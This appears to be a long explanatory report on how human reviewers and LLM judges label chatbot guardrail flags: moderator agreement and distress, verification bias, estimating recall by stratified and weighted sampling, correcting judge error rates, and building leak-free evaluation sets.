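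The clinicians who assessed ChatGPT's replies to distressed users agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If they judged about half of the replies desirable, that corresponds to a kappa of only 0.42 to 0.54. They were experts, so more training may not remove the remaining disagreement. The two annotators who were shown some items again without being told sometimes labeled the same item differently. People who often change their own labels are unlikely to agree closely with others.

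Agreement also depends heavily on which cases people see. In a pilot for *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026), participants judged whether disturbing images broke Facebook's rules. More than 93% said yes for each of 14 images. For ten others, the share ranged from about 35% to 89%. One of these ten showed a knife at someone's neck but no visible injury.

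Park and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88 for their test comments, but they had chosen comments on which at least two of them agreed. Even on these fairly clear cases, participants differed widely. Among those who saw the original text, one person deleted 5% of the hateful comments and another deleted 98%. On average, this group deleted 62% of the hateful comments and about 4% of the harmless ones. Most participants had never worked as moderators, and training might narrow the range, but the results show how much a decision can depend on the reviewer.

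### Distress among moderators

Content moderators often work much faster than the three minutes per flag assumed for the invented service. They often have 10 to 30 seconds for a decision and may make thousands in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025). Lewitzka and colleagues cite reports of 700 to 2,000 cases a day and a 98% accuracy target. Experts agree only about three-quarters of the time on borderline cases, so for those cases such a target partly measures whether moderators can guess the auditor's decision.

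Spence and DeMarco surveyed moderators at one international entertainment company, and 160 of the roughly 200 moderators there answered. Of those who answered, 24.4% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and about a third scored in a range associated with clinical depression. More than three-quarters had seen hate speech at work, and 34.4% had seen material showing child sexual abuse.

The company survey's main strength is its 80% response rate. The true share of distressed moderators was between about 20%, if none of the roughly 40 people who didn't respond was distressed, and about 40%, if all of them were. Earlier surveys by Spence and others recruited moderators anonymously online and found moderate to severe distress in 34.6%. Traumatised people may have been more likely to respond to those surveys, and nobody could check that every respondent was a moderator.

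The lower figure does not prove that the online surveys' estimates were too high. The company's moderators were younger, worked mostly in Asia and had spent an average of 21 months in the job, compared with 52 months in the earlier sample. A survey of current staff also leaves out anyone who quit because of the work. The short average tenure may reflect high turnover, but it could also result from a lot of recent hiring.

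In one survey, moderators who saw distressing content every day scored 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. The survey cannot show that exposure caused the difference, because distressed people may also find more of the same content upsetting. Half of the 89 respondents who had moved to moderation from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

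Staff who used the company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (trauma from exposure to other people's suffering), but they were no less distressed in general. Staff who worried about confidentiality were considerably more distressed. Counselling may therefore do little good if staff suspect that the service reports to their manager, although distress could also make people more suspicious.

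Less is known about people who review AI outputs. *When Testing AI Tests Us* compares moderators with red-teamers, who try to make a model produce harmful material so that its makers can fix the weakness. Red-teamers have to think up harmful requests as well as read the results. A flag reviewer's work is closer to a moderator's, but it often involves reading a long private conversation with someone in distress, which may affect the reviewer differently from a brief look at a violent image.

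### Blurring, greyscale and softer wording

Facebook lets its moderators blur images or view them in greyscale. Lewitzka and colleagues had 309 online workers judge 32 images, most of them disturbing, and randomly assigned each worker to see them unaltered, blurred or in greyscale. Mood and anxiety worsened by about the same amount in all three groups, and neither blurring nor greyscale reduced the unwanted memories participants reported afterwards.

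In a second study, 365 people chose their own image format. The 110 who picked blur or greyscale mostly believed it had softened the impact, but their mood and anxiety worsened as much as everyone else's. They also found their unwanted memories more distressing than the other participants did, perhaps because more sensitive people had chosen the altered images.

The changes didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. In every group, participants recognised more than 13 of 14 clear violations on average. This is weak evidence that blurring doesn't reduce accuracy on harder decisions, because nearly everyone gets clear cases right, and the team had excluded people who missed more than three of them.

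Earlier trials were somewhat more encouraging. In one trial described by Lewitzka and colleagues, professional moderators worked for two weeks with normal images and then two weeks with altered ones. Greyscale improved positive feelings among 76 moderators, while blurring reduced them among 37, and neither affected negative feelings. The moderators knew which version they were seeing and may have expected it to help. In another experiment, people who could adjust the blur with a slider felt better than people who saw unblurred images. On balance, greyscale is easy enough to offer as an option, but moderators' exposure still needs to be reduced.

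Most flagged chatbot conversations are text, which is harder to soften without changing its meaning. Park and colleagues tried hiding the target of a hateful comment, replacing offensive phrases with milder ones, or doing both and letting people click to see the original. None of these reduced fatigue or improved mood. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 80% in all groups. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

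The milder wording raised the average time for 100 comments from 18 minutes to 26. A similar slowdown would increase the invented service's minimum staff from 90 reviewers a day to 130. All the altered versions also made hateful comments seem less severe. That could be dangerous in a queue where reviewers judge whether a threat is credible, because the exact words are part of the evidence.

Park and colleagues also summarise two trials in which people viewed pleasant pictures or videos during breaks. Videos of landscapes and baby animals reduced negative emotions among people who labelled footage of car accidents, but similar images did not help people who moderated racist, sexist and threatening text.

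### Seeded items, hidden verdicts and shorter shifts

Airports in many countries insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real luggage to train screeners and monitor their performance. Review teams can do the same by adding flags with known correct answers to the queue. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such items also make people more alert. Students searched displays for target letters that rarely appeared, and the researchers added displays that always contained one. In one experiment with 32 students, the hit rate on the original displays rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant rise in false alarms.

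The benefit of seeding did not extend to kinds of target that were never seeded. If the same is true of reviewers, seeding a queue only with spam would not help them notice threats. Results from other settings are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people read each scan, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites an experiment in which bursts of common targets improved detection but also increased false alarms.

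Seeding at the rate Becker and colleagues used in their first experiment, one extra item for every five real ones, would add 2,160 items a day at the invented service, enough work for 18 more reviewers. If the seeded items were all violations, each reviewer's 120 daily items would include about 27 violations instead of 9. Because daily exposure is linked to distress, a gain measured in letter searches is a weak justification for that increase.

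Two seeded items per reviewer per day would be enough to monitor accuracy. After 20 shifts, each reviewer would have judged 40, enough to estimate an accuracy of 80% to within about 12 percentage points. The items don't need to be graphic, but they should cover every serious category and include subtle cases, since even an inattentive reviewer may catch the flagrant ones. Some should be harmless, so that reviewers can't score well by upholding every flag.

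A company can't hide from reviewers that something in the queue was flagged, but it can hide the guardrail's score, suspected category and explanation until they have recorded a first decision. The software could then show this information, let the reviewer change the decision, and store both versions. The final decision could determine what happens to the user, and the first would be a more independent label for testing the guardrail. The extra step takes time, so in an urgent queue it may make sense only for a random share of cases.

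None of these experiments supports a particular maximum shift length. Moderators who saw distressing content weekly or monthly were hardly more distressed than those who saw it less often, which makes rotation worth trying. If the relationship is causal, sharing the worst queue among five people, one day a week each, would do less harm than giving it to one person every day. All five would need training to judge those cases, and a small team may not have five people who read the language. A company could find out when its own reviewers' accuracy starts to fall by analysing their decisions on hidden repeats and seeded items by hour and by day.

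## What labels on flagged turns can and cannot measure

Reviewers can judge only the turns they see, which in most review queues are the turns the guardrail flagged. Their labels are therefore good evidence of the guardrail's precision but give almost no information about its recall, even if the reviewers make no mistakes.

### Precision without recall

The invented service's guardrail flags 10,799 turns a day, and 800 of them are violations. Reviewers can measure precision by labeling a random sample of the flags. In a sample of 500, careful reviewers would find about 37 violations, for an estimated precision of 7.4%, give or take about 2 percentage points.

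The company can also work out the false positive rate from the flags. It handled 10,000,000 turns, nearly all of them harmless, so dividing the 9,999 false flags by the number of harmless turns gives about 0.1% whether the guardrail missed 200 violations or 10,000.

Recall is 800 ÷ (800 + missed violations), and the number of missed violations is unknown. Recall would be 80% with 200 misses and under 4% with 20,000, but the queue would look the same in both cases. Calculating recall from the reviewed turns alone would give 100% for any guardrail, because every violation in that data is one the guardrail flagged.

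Medical researchers call this error verification bias. It arises when only the cases that a test marked positive have their true status checked, and in a milder form when doctors also check a few of the negatives. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of a cancer scan for 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But those 5 missed cancers came from a tenth of the patients with normal scans, so that whole group probably had about 50. Scaling up both groups this way lowers the scan's estimated recall to 57%.

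A company can make the same correction only if someone reads some unflagged turns as carefully as the flagged ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test looks better than it is when doctors use a better method to check its positive results than its negative ones. The same would happen if adjudicators checked the flagged turns while raters skimmed the unflagged ones and missed subtle violations.

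### How a guardrail can look better while missing more

The stricter threshold in the staffing example raised precision from 7.4% to 13.0% but missed 50 more violations a day. A dashboard built on reviewed flags would show the increase in precision but not the additional missed violations.

In this case, the company can use old labels to measure the loss. Every turn that the stricter setting flags was also flagged at the original one, so the company can count how many of the 800 known violations fall below the new threshold. It can also compare two guardrails by running both on the same traffic and having people review the flags from each. The total number of violations is the same for both, so the ratio of their recalls equals the ratio of the violations they catch. If one guardrail catches 800 and the other 880, the second has 10% higher recall, even though neither recall is known. This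 comparison stops working once the company switches one guardrail off, because people no longer review the turns that only that guardrail would have flagged.

Retraining a guardrail on its own reviewed flags is riskier. In *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) study models that receive labels only for cases they mark positive, as a bank learns whether a customer repays only if it grants the loan. They prove that a model repeatedly retrained on these labels may never correct some of its errors. In the proof, a tenth of all cases belong to a type that shares no features with the others and lies just above the cutoff. If a few noisy early labels push the model's estimate for that type below the cutoff, the model stops marking those cases positive. It then gets no more labels for them, so the estimate stays wrong and the losses keep growing.

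An estimate that is too high gets corrected, since reviewers dismiss the resulting flags and the next round of training lowers it. But if the estimate for threats phrased in one community's slang is too low, the guardrail could stop flagging them, and reviewers would not see the examples needed to raise it. The proof covers fairly simple statistical models, and a guardrail built on a language model may recognise the slang from what it learned elsewhere. Even then, labels on flags correct only its false alarms, because they never include a violation that it missed.

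Jiang and colleagues' remedy is to mark a case positive when the model is unsure enough that the true value could be above the cutoff. They also describe an older remedy, which turns a few negative predictions into positive ones at random. In a review queue, both would send reviewers some turns that the guardrail would have let through.

### Searching the unflagged turns

The invented service has 9,989,201 unflagged turns a day, of which 200 are violations. If reviewers read a random sample of 3,000 of these turns, there is about a 94% chance that the sample contains no violations.

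There may still be missed violations even though the sample contained none. By a rule of thumb called the rule of three, if an event does not occur in n random cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Here that is 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%, which would mean up to about 9,990 missed violations. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 7.4% (800 ÷ 10,790) to 100%. The lower figure matches the guardrail's precision only by coincidence.

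If the sample contained one violation, the estimate would change to about 3,330 misses and a recall of 19%. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medical research. One study of a cervical cancer test found no false negatives and reported a recall of 100% after correcting for verification bias. A single false negative would have lowered the recall to about 70%.

A larger random sample improves the estimate only slowly. To estimate the number of misses to within 20%, reviewers would have to read more than three million of the day's turns.

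Reviewers can find misses with fewer labels by sampling unflagged turns that score just below the guardrail's threshold, because many missed violations fall there. Suppose that 150 of the 200 missed violations are among the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged turns. A random sample of 10,000 turns from that band should contain about 15 violations. Each sampled turn represents ten, so the estimate is 150 misses in the band, with a 95% interval of roughly 84 to 247. Even 84 misses would put recall at about 90%, which is enough to refute a claim that the guardrail catches 95% of violations.

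The other 50 misses are spread over nearly 9.9 million turns that the guardrail scored as safer. They may be in a language it handles badly, use code words, or look harmless one message at a time. A sample from the high-scoring band can't show whether there are 50 or 5,000. If reviewers also read 100,000 of the lower-scoring turns and found no misses, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 300 misses there, and recall would be at least about 60%. At three minutes a turn, this would take 5,000 hours.

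User reports can turn up violations that sampling would miss, but people don't report at random. Agarwal and colleagues show that confirmed reports still give a minimum number of misses. If reviewers confirm 40 reported violations among the unflagged turns, the invented guardrail missed at least 40, so its recall is at most 95%. Appeals can give a similar minimum for wrongful removals. In one of their examples, a platform that promised an error rate of at most 3% reverses 47,000 of a million removals, or 4.7%. The platform has missed its target unless more than 36% of those reversals did not correct a real mistake. Such counts can show that a system is worse than its owner says, but they can't show that it is good, because many errors may never be reported or appealed.

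### Stratified and weighted sampling

The calculation for the high-scoring band is a simple case of stratified sampling, in which people sample each band separately and scale up what they find:

estimated misses = sum over all bands of (turns in the band ÷ turns sampled from it) × violations found.

Weighted sampling gives each turn its own chance of selection. Each violation found counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection. A violating turn with a 1 in 50 chance counts as 50 if it enters the sample and as 0 if it doesn't, so on average it counts as 1. The estimate is therefore right on average provided that every turn has a known chance above zero, even if the scores are poor, though poor scores make it less precise.

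It matters how the company divides the labels between bands. The most precise estimate comes from sampling each band in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of the labels in it. When violations are rare, this is close to the square root of (turns in the band × violations in the band). For the invented service, 13,000 labels could give these results:

| Way of dividing 13,000 labels | High-scoring band | All other unflagged turns | Typical error in the estimate of 200 misses |
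|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple random sample | about 130 | about 12,870 | 392 |
| Mostly from the band | 10,000 | 3,000 | 408 |
| Most precise split | about 1,930 | about 11,070 | 229 |

Reading mostly the high-scoring band finds the most violations, which is useful for retraining. But it measures total misses no better than a simple random sample, because each of the 3,000 turns read from outside the band has to represent about 3,300 turns. Even with the best split, the typical error is larger than the number of misses. If 198 of the 200 misses scored high enough to fall in the band, the best split would reduce the error to about 78. The benefit of stratified sampling therefore depends heavily on how few violations the guardrail scores as safe.

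*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses a model to find records of harm to pregnant women in police crash reports. The team sampled most heavily where the model was unsure. They drew 100 reports with a model probability above 0.95, 25 below 0.30, and many more from the range between, then reweighted the results. Reviewers therefore read fewer obvious cases. But if they find no misses among 25 low-scoring reports, the miss rate in that group could still be about 11%.

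*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out that the best design for finding a rare error would, in theory, sample only the cases that contain it. Nobody knows which cases those are before labelling them, so the paper proposes dividing cases into bands, which limits the damage from unreliable scores, and favouring the cases more likely to contain the error within each band.

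### Accuracy under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires services to report accuracy but does not define it. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, propose defining it as precision and recall. They connect each measure to a right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Precision reflects how well a platform respects freedom of expression, because wrongful removals interfere with that right. Recall reflects the right to non-discrimination, because missed hate speech leaves discrimination in place.

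A high accuracy figure can hide a filter's failures. A crude filter built from ten keywords was tested on 1.7 million news comments, 5.9% of them toxic. It classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly, but it caught only 33% of the toxic ones, and only 58% of the comments it removed were toxic. A platform could truthfully report the 95% figure and leave out the other two.

To measure recall, Wei and colleagues score the content that remains visible with a separate classifier and divide it into bands with equal numbers of comments. People label a small pilot sample from each band, and the results determine how to divide the remaining labels among the bands. On the news comments, the best version of this method needed about half as many labels as random sampling, and the worst needed no fewer.

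They then applied the method to personal attacks in six Reddit communities. The estimated share of attacks that moderators removed ranged from about 10% in a politics forum to 84% in a legal advice forum. These are upper limits. The team couldn't see why moderators had removed comments, so it assumed that every removed comment was an attack. Moderators of the legal advice forum also remove many off-topic comments, so its true figure may be much lower.

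Between 1.5% and 7% of the visible comments in those communities were personal attacks. Measuring recall is much harder for a chatbot when only one in 50,000 of its unflagged turns contains a violation. Wei and colleagues calculate that a random sample needs about 1,500 labels to estimate a rate of 5.9% to within 20%, but about 96,000 for a rate of 0.1%. Halving the labeling would still leave far too much for the invented service.

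Two studies of the social network Bluesky show why a report should include both precision and recall. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) measured precision on a sample of flagged posts and recall on a sample from the whole stream of posts. All 111 sampled posts that Bluesky had labelled as pornography were unsafe, so the label's precision was high, but this result doesn't show how much pornography Bluesky missed. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) judged 83.7% of moderated posts and 2.7% of randomly chosen posts unsafe. It concluded that harmful posts can escape Bluesky's mix of software and human moderators.

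### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest has used weighted sampling every day for more than a year. Dobi and colleagues write that the system measures the share of views that went to posts breaking a given policy, so a violating post that a million people saw counts far more than one that nobody opened.

Each post gets a sampling weight:

weight = viewsᵛ × (risk scoreᵍ + ε).

The risk score comes from Pinterest's enforcement models. The exponents v and g determine how strongly views and risk affect selection, and both are 1 in production. The small constant ε gives every post in the pool some chance of selection. A post without a score gets a substitute, such as the day's median, so new posts stay in the pool. A post's chance p on each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights.

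The estimate then reverses the effect of this uneven selection:

estimated prevalence = sum of (views × label ÷ p) ÷ sum of (views ÷ p),

where the label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. With both exponents at 1 and a tiny ε, the views cancel out and each sampled post counts as 1 ÷ its risk score. Suppose the sample contains 100 posts with a score of 0.5, ten of them violations, and 100 harmless posts with a score of 0.01. A simple count gives a violation rate of 5%. The weighted estimate is (10 ÷ 0.5) ÷ (100 ÷ 0.5 + 100 ÷ 0.01), or about 0.2%, because the low-scoring posts represent many more views.

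In production, this approach put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as selection by views alone. But relying too heavily on the risk score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, an exponent of 4 filled 20% of the sample with violations but made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as an exponent of 1 did, because a handful of low-scoring posts with very large weights dominated the result. When the team made the simulated scores less accurate, the estimate was still correct on average, but its interval widened by up to 63%.

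The language model labels the sampled posts from their text and images, following instructions that policy experts have reviewed. Before Pinterest launches a measurement, the model must pass a gold-set test and the comparison with majority votes of three people. After launch, people check a random part of the daily sample, and the team retests the model on refreshed gold sets.

These checks matter because models differ widely. For one policy, individual models' recall ranged from 14 percentage points below one trained human reviewer's to 4 points above it. A majority vote of three models came within 2 points of the reviewer on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall. A majority vote of three people beat the single reviewer by about 3 points.

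Dobi and colleagues report that labelling takes about a fifteenth as long and costs less than a tenth as much as an all-human process. Pinterest can now measure the prevalence of violations daily instead of monthly or quarterly. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, it can detect weekly changes in prevalence of about 5% to 6.5%. It keeps the actual prevalence confidential, so outsiders can't compare its estimates with their own.

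A chatbot company could use the same design with the guardrail's score as the risk score. Most turns have only one reader, so the company could leave out view counts. Recall would be the number of confirmed violations among the flagged turns divided by the estimated total number of violations. But Pinterest measures how much harmful content people see, which takes fewer labels than finding the rare violations that a guardrail scored as safe.

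### When reviewers are wrong

So far, the calculations have assumed that whoever labels a turn gets it right. Real reviewers uphold some false flags and dismiss some true ones, which changes the rate they report:

observed rate = false positive rate + net detection rate × true rate.

The two error measures here describe the reviewers, not the guardrail. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) defines the net detection rate as recall minus false positive rate, which statisticians call Youden's J. A perfect reviewer scores 1. A reviewer who upholds every flag, dismisses every flag or decides by coin toss scores 0.

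Suppose the invented service's reviewers uphold 90% of true flags and 5% of false ones. Each day they correctly uphold 720 of the 800 true flags and wrongly uphold about 500 of the 9,999 false ones. They would report a precision of 11.3%, when the true figure is 7.4%. Whether they overstate or understate precision depends on the share of flags that are true. If that share were 90%, the same reviewers would report 81.5%.

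Rearranging the formula gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) ÷ net detection rate.

Here it gives (11.3% − 5%) ÷ 0.85, which is 7.4%.

The net detection rate also shows how much of a real change reviewers will detect. When the stricter threshold raises precision by 5.6 points, these reviewers report a rise of only about 4.8. Luo and Gao use the measure at Meta to track how well people and LLM judges label conversations with business chatbots. Unlike precision, the rate doesn't change merely because violations become more or less common.

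The net detection rate is a poor way to choose a guardrail because it gives recall and the false positive rate equal weight. The invented guardrail's net detection rate is about 0.80. A guardrail with 85% recall and a 5% false positive rate would score the same and flag about 500,000 turns a day.

Reviewers' false positives distort the count most in a search for missed violations. In the sample of 10,000 high-scoring unflagged turns, these reviewers would report about 513 violations, although only 15 are real. Scaling that up to the whole band would give 5,130 misses instead of 150. The correction brings the estimate back to 150 on average, but chance variation alone would leave a 95% margin of about ±510. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the reviewers' assumed false positive rate would shift the estimate by another 118. Having adjudicators check all 513 reported violations is better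 because it removes most false positives directly, though the count would still omit the one or two real violations that the reviewers overlooked.

### LLM judges and changing error rates

LLM judges can label far more turns than people can. Like people, though, they mark some correct outputs as wrong and some wrong outputs as correct. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show that the share of outputs a judge marks as correct is usually a biased estimate of the true share. They recommend running the judge on a calibration set of examples that people have also labelled, then using its error rates there to adjust the estimate with the Rogan–Gladen correction. Reports should give a confidence interval that reflects the limited size of both the test set and the calibration set. In a simulation, intervals based on the raw score almost never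 contained the true value, while the corrected ones did about 95% of the time.

If r is the judge's recall, f its false positive rate and t the corrected rate, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[observed rate × (1 − observed rate) ÷ n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f) ÷ m₀ + t² × r(1 − r) ÷ m₁] ÷ (r − f)²,

where n is the number of turns that the judge labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and violating turns in the calibration set. Suppose an LLM judge replaces the reviewers and has the same error rates. With 100 calibration examples of each kind, the corrected precision of 7.4% has a margin of about 4.7 points either way. Raising the number of harmless examples to 1,000 reduces the margin to 1.7 points, while adding more violating ones would hardly help. Dobi and colleagues also put most of their checking effort into harmless examples. They apply the correction only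 when the labelling model's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when its disagreement with people becomes large enough to look like a real trend.

It may be better to skip the judge and use the human labels directly. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is correct on 95% of each kind of case gives a more precise result than human labels alone only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. An LLM judge could therefore help slightly to measure the invented guardrail's precision, but not to estimate how many violations the guardrail missed. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on a benchmark of chatbot answers, and none was good enough to improve on human labels alone.

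A company can also use the judge only to find possible violations for people to check. If the judge reads a million unflagged turns, of which about 20 are violations, and wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless ones, people would have to check about 1,000 turns to find the real violations. Nobody would check the turns that the judge passed, so the violations it missed would stay hidden, and the results would still have verification bias.

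The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the judge's error rates on violating and harmless turns separately, so the calibration set doesn't need the same mix as the traffic, which helps when violations become more or less common. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this by changing the mix in the calibration set. The estimate's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while a rival method was off by up to 14.

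Correcting measured precision for reviewers' errors works only if their error rates stay the same, and they may not when the guardrail changes. Suppose a new version has the same 7.4% precision as the old one, but its false flags are harder to recognise, so reviewers wrongly uphold 8% of them instead of 5%. Reviewers would then uphold 14.1% of all flags. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives a precision of 10.7%, so the new guardrail would seem much better even though its precision hasn't changed.

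*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured this kind of error in comparisons between versions of coding agents, using tests of the code to determine which version was better. Correcting an LLM judge's verdicts on a new version with the judge's error rates on the previous version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Testing the judge again on a fixed gold set would not have revealed the problem, because the old examples don't contain the new version's mistakes.

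A low net detection rate magnifies such errors because the correction divides by it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions where one was 4.8 points more accurate. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates put the more accurate model 22 or 33 points behind, depending on the judge, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's net detection rate for each model and making weaker claims if the rate is low or differs between models.

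Very small calibration sets can produce impossible estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three human-labelled examples of one kind for a set of film recommendations, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. A perfect score on a small set is also weak evidence. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 calibration examples for each system it compared, and treated the judge's recall as uncertain even when the judge had missed nothing.

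A judge's catch rate must also be measured in the same unit as the failure rate it is used to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer-service conversations that caught about a fifth of known failure patterns. If it also caught a fifth of individual bad turns and raised no false alarms, a reported failure rate of 10% would mean a true rate of about 50%. But a judge can miss a rare pattern entirely and still catch most bad turns, so the paper presents such figures as rough illustrations.

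The safest way to keep error rates current is to have people label a fresh random sample of the turns the judge is grading. Prediction-powered inference then takes the average human label in that sample and adds the judge's average on all turns minus its average on the sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found this more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it identified the better model but put that model's lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8.

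All of these methods treat the human labels in the calibration sample as correct. Agarwal and colleagues warn that guardrails, reviewers and auditors working from the same policy may misread it in the same way. If they all mistake a coded threat for a joke, it will count as harmless in the flag queue, the audit sample and the gold set, and no correction will recover it.

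## Turning reviewers' decisions into evaluation sets

Error rates are only as reliable as the labels used to calculate them, and a closed case records what a reviewer did but seldom includes a label. To make a case into a test item, someone has to decide whether a particular turn broke a particular version of the policy, and save enough detail for others to check that judgment later.

### Why an action is not a label

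Records of actions can mislead in ways that only insiders notice. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that learned to decide damaged-parcel appeals from the work of expert auditors at a logistics carrier. The carrier's system displayed each parcel's current liability code, which an auditor might have just changed while deciding the appeal. The software's rules treated it as the original code, and accuracy fell from 90% to 70% in one round of development. Headquarters also sometimes acted on an appeal without granting the appellant's request, so a record of "action taken" didn't necessarily mean the appeal had been accepted.

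Entries such as "account banned" are ambiguous in a chatbot company's records, and "alert dismissed" may mean only that the alert duplicated an earlier one. The evaluation label therefore needs its own field, with a question such as "Does this turn break rule 4 in version 12 of the policy?" and the answers yes, no and cannot tell.

### A borderline case

Suppose version 12 of a policy forbids users from asking for help threatening a real person but allows threats in fiction. A user complains that a landlord called Dale has kept a deposit, then asks for a scene in which a character sends Dale a letter that makes him scared to open his front door. The guardrail scores this message 0.64, above the threshold of 0.60, and flags it. The model replies with a stiff but lawful demand for the money. The reviewer sees no danger and dismisses the alert.

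A week later, the case turns up in a random sample of flags for labelling. Two reviewers read the whole conversation without seeing the score or the dismissal. One labels the user's message harmless because the policy allows fiction, while the other labels it a violation because Dale is real and the letter seems to be meant for him.

An adjudicator reads their reasons and decides that neither has misread the policy. Version 12 doesn't cover a fictional scene that contains a usable threat to a real person. The adjudicator records "policy unclear" and sends the case to the people who write the policy. In version 13, they add that presenting a threat as fiction does not excuse it if the conversation suggests that a real person will receive it, and they include the landlord letter as an example. The adjudicator then labels the message a violation under version 13.

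The finished record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Turn judged | The user's fourth message (the model's reply has its own record) |
| Context seen | The whole conversation, but no other chats from the account |
| Policy version | 12, then 13 |
| Guardrail version, score and threshold | Version 8, 0.64, 0.60 |
| Reason for selection | Random sample of flags |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 20 |
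| Individual labels | Reviewer A: harmless, fiction. Reviewer B: violation, real target |
| Final label | Version 12: policy unclear. Version 13: violation |
| Action taken | Alert dismissed |
| Permitted use | Testing and training, with names replaced, until a set deletion date |

The context field shows whether two reviewers really disagreed. Someone who saw only the flagged message would not have known that Dale existed, so a "harmless" label from that person would reflect missing information. The weighted estimates described in the previous section require the chance of selection, which nobody can reliably reconstruct months later. The final label and the action differ here because the user broke the rule as it now stands but nobody needed protection.

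Some review tools already store much of this. Datadog's manual *Annotation Queues* describes how its software keeps each reviewer's answer and reasoning, marks disagreements, and lets a manager save a separate final score. But if a team exports the reviewers' combined answers instead of the final score, a tie on a yes-or-no question becomes "true". With one vote each way, the landlord message would enter the test set as a violation if the question was "Does this break the policy?" and as harmless if it was "Is this allowed?"

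When reviewers choose between categories, Datadog's combined result includes only the categories that every reviewer selected. If two reviewers agree that a message is a violation but choose different categories, the result is an empty list, which a poorly written script might count as harmless. The export also includes each reviewer's answers, so the team can recompute the result. By default, the review screen shows the results of automatic evaluations, which may influence reviewers' decisions in their favour.

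*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's system for limiting what its customer-facing agents will do. A stronger language model labels sampled interactions without seeing the guardrail's verdict. Where the two disagree, the disagreement counts only as a reason to look at the case until independent adjudication settles it. Adjudication also covers a sample of the cases where they agree, because both models may have made the same mistake.

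### Four sets with different uses

Once a case has a trustworthy label, it can go into one of four sets.

| Set | What goes in | Main use | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression set | Past failures with corrected labels | Checking that a new version doesn't repeat them | How common failures are |
| Gold set | Clear and difficult examples with expert labels | Comparing guardrails, LLM judges and reviewers | Error rates on real traffic, unless its mix matches |
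| Audit sample | Fresh turns, flagged and unflagged, drawn with known chances | Estimating current error rates | Much about very rare violations, unless it is huge |
| Training data | Whatever is most useful for teaching the guardrail | Improving the guardrail | How well the guardrail handles new cases |

A regression set makes nearly any new guardrail look like an improvement. Suppose the set consists of 200 violations that the old version missed, and the new version catches 120 of them. The old version scores 0% by construction and the new one 60%, but the new one may miss just as many violations that the old one caught. Zha and colleagues guard against this by accepting a rule change only if it doesn't break cases that the rules previously got right. A regression set should also include some past successes, especially harmless turns that resemble the failures.

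Pal and colleagues test each new policy on three pools: clear-cut examples, attacks and difficult boundary cases, and samples of live traffic. It must meet preset thresholds on all three, so a large gain against attacks can't hide a rise in blocked customers.

In *Review Queues*, a post about a tool from the software project MLflow, Kafrouni suggests using reviewers' pass-or-fail decisions both to fine-tune an AI product and to train a second model that grades it. If both models learn from the same decisions, they can pick up the same mistakes from reviewers, and the grader will then mark those mistakes as correct. Kafrouni also recommends periodic human checks of the grader, but these help only if they use cases that neither model was trained on.

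### Leakage and near-duplicates

Leakage occurs when information about the test items reaches the guardrail, or the people who tune it, before the test. In the simplest case, the same message appears in both the training data and the test set. Near-duplicates are harder to notice and can do as much damage.

Pal and colleagues keep related conversations, near-duplicates and variants from one attack campaign on the same side of the split between training and test data, and they limit how many examples can come from any one source. Without these steps, a test can overstate how well a guardrail catches new kinds of violation. Suppose one spammer sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a message, and a random split puts 80 of them in the test set with 20 unrelated violations. A guardrail trained on the other versions catches all 80, but only 10 of the unrelated violations. Its measured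 recall is 90%, while its recall on new kinds of violation is 50%.

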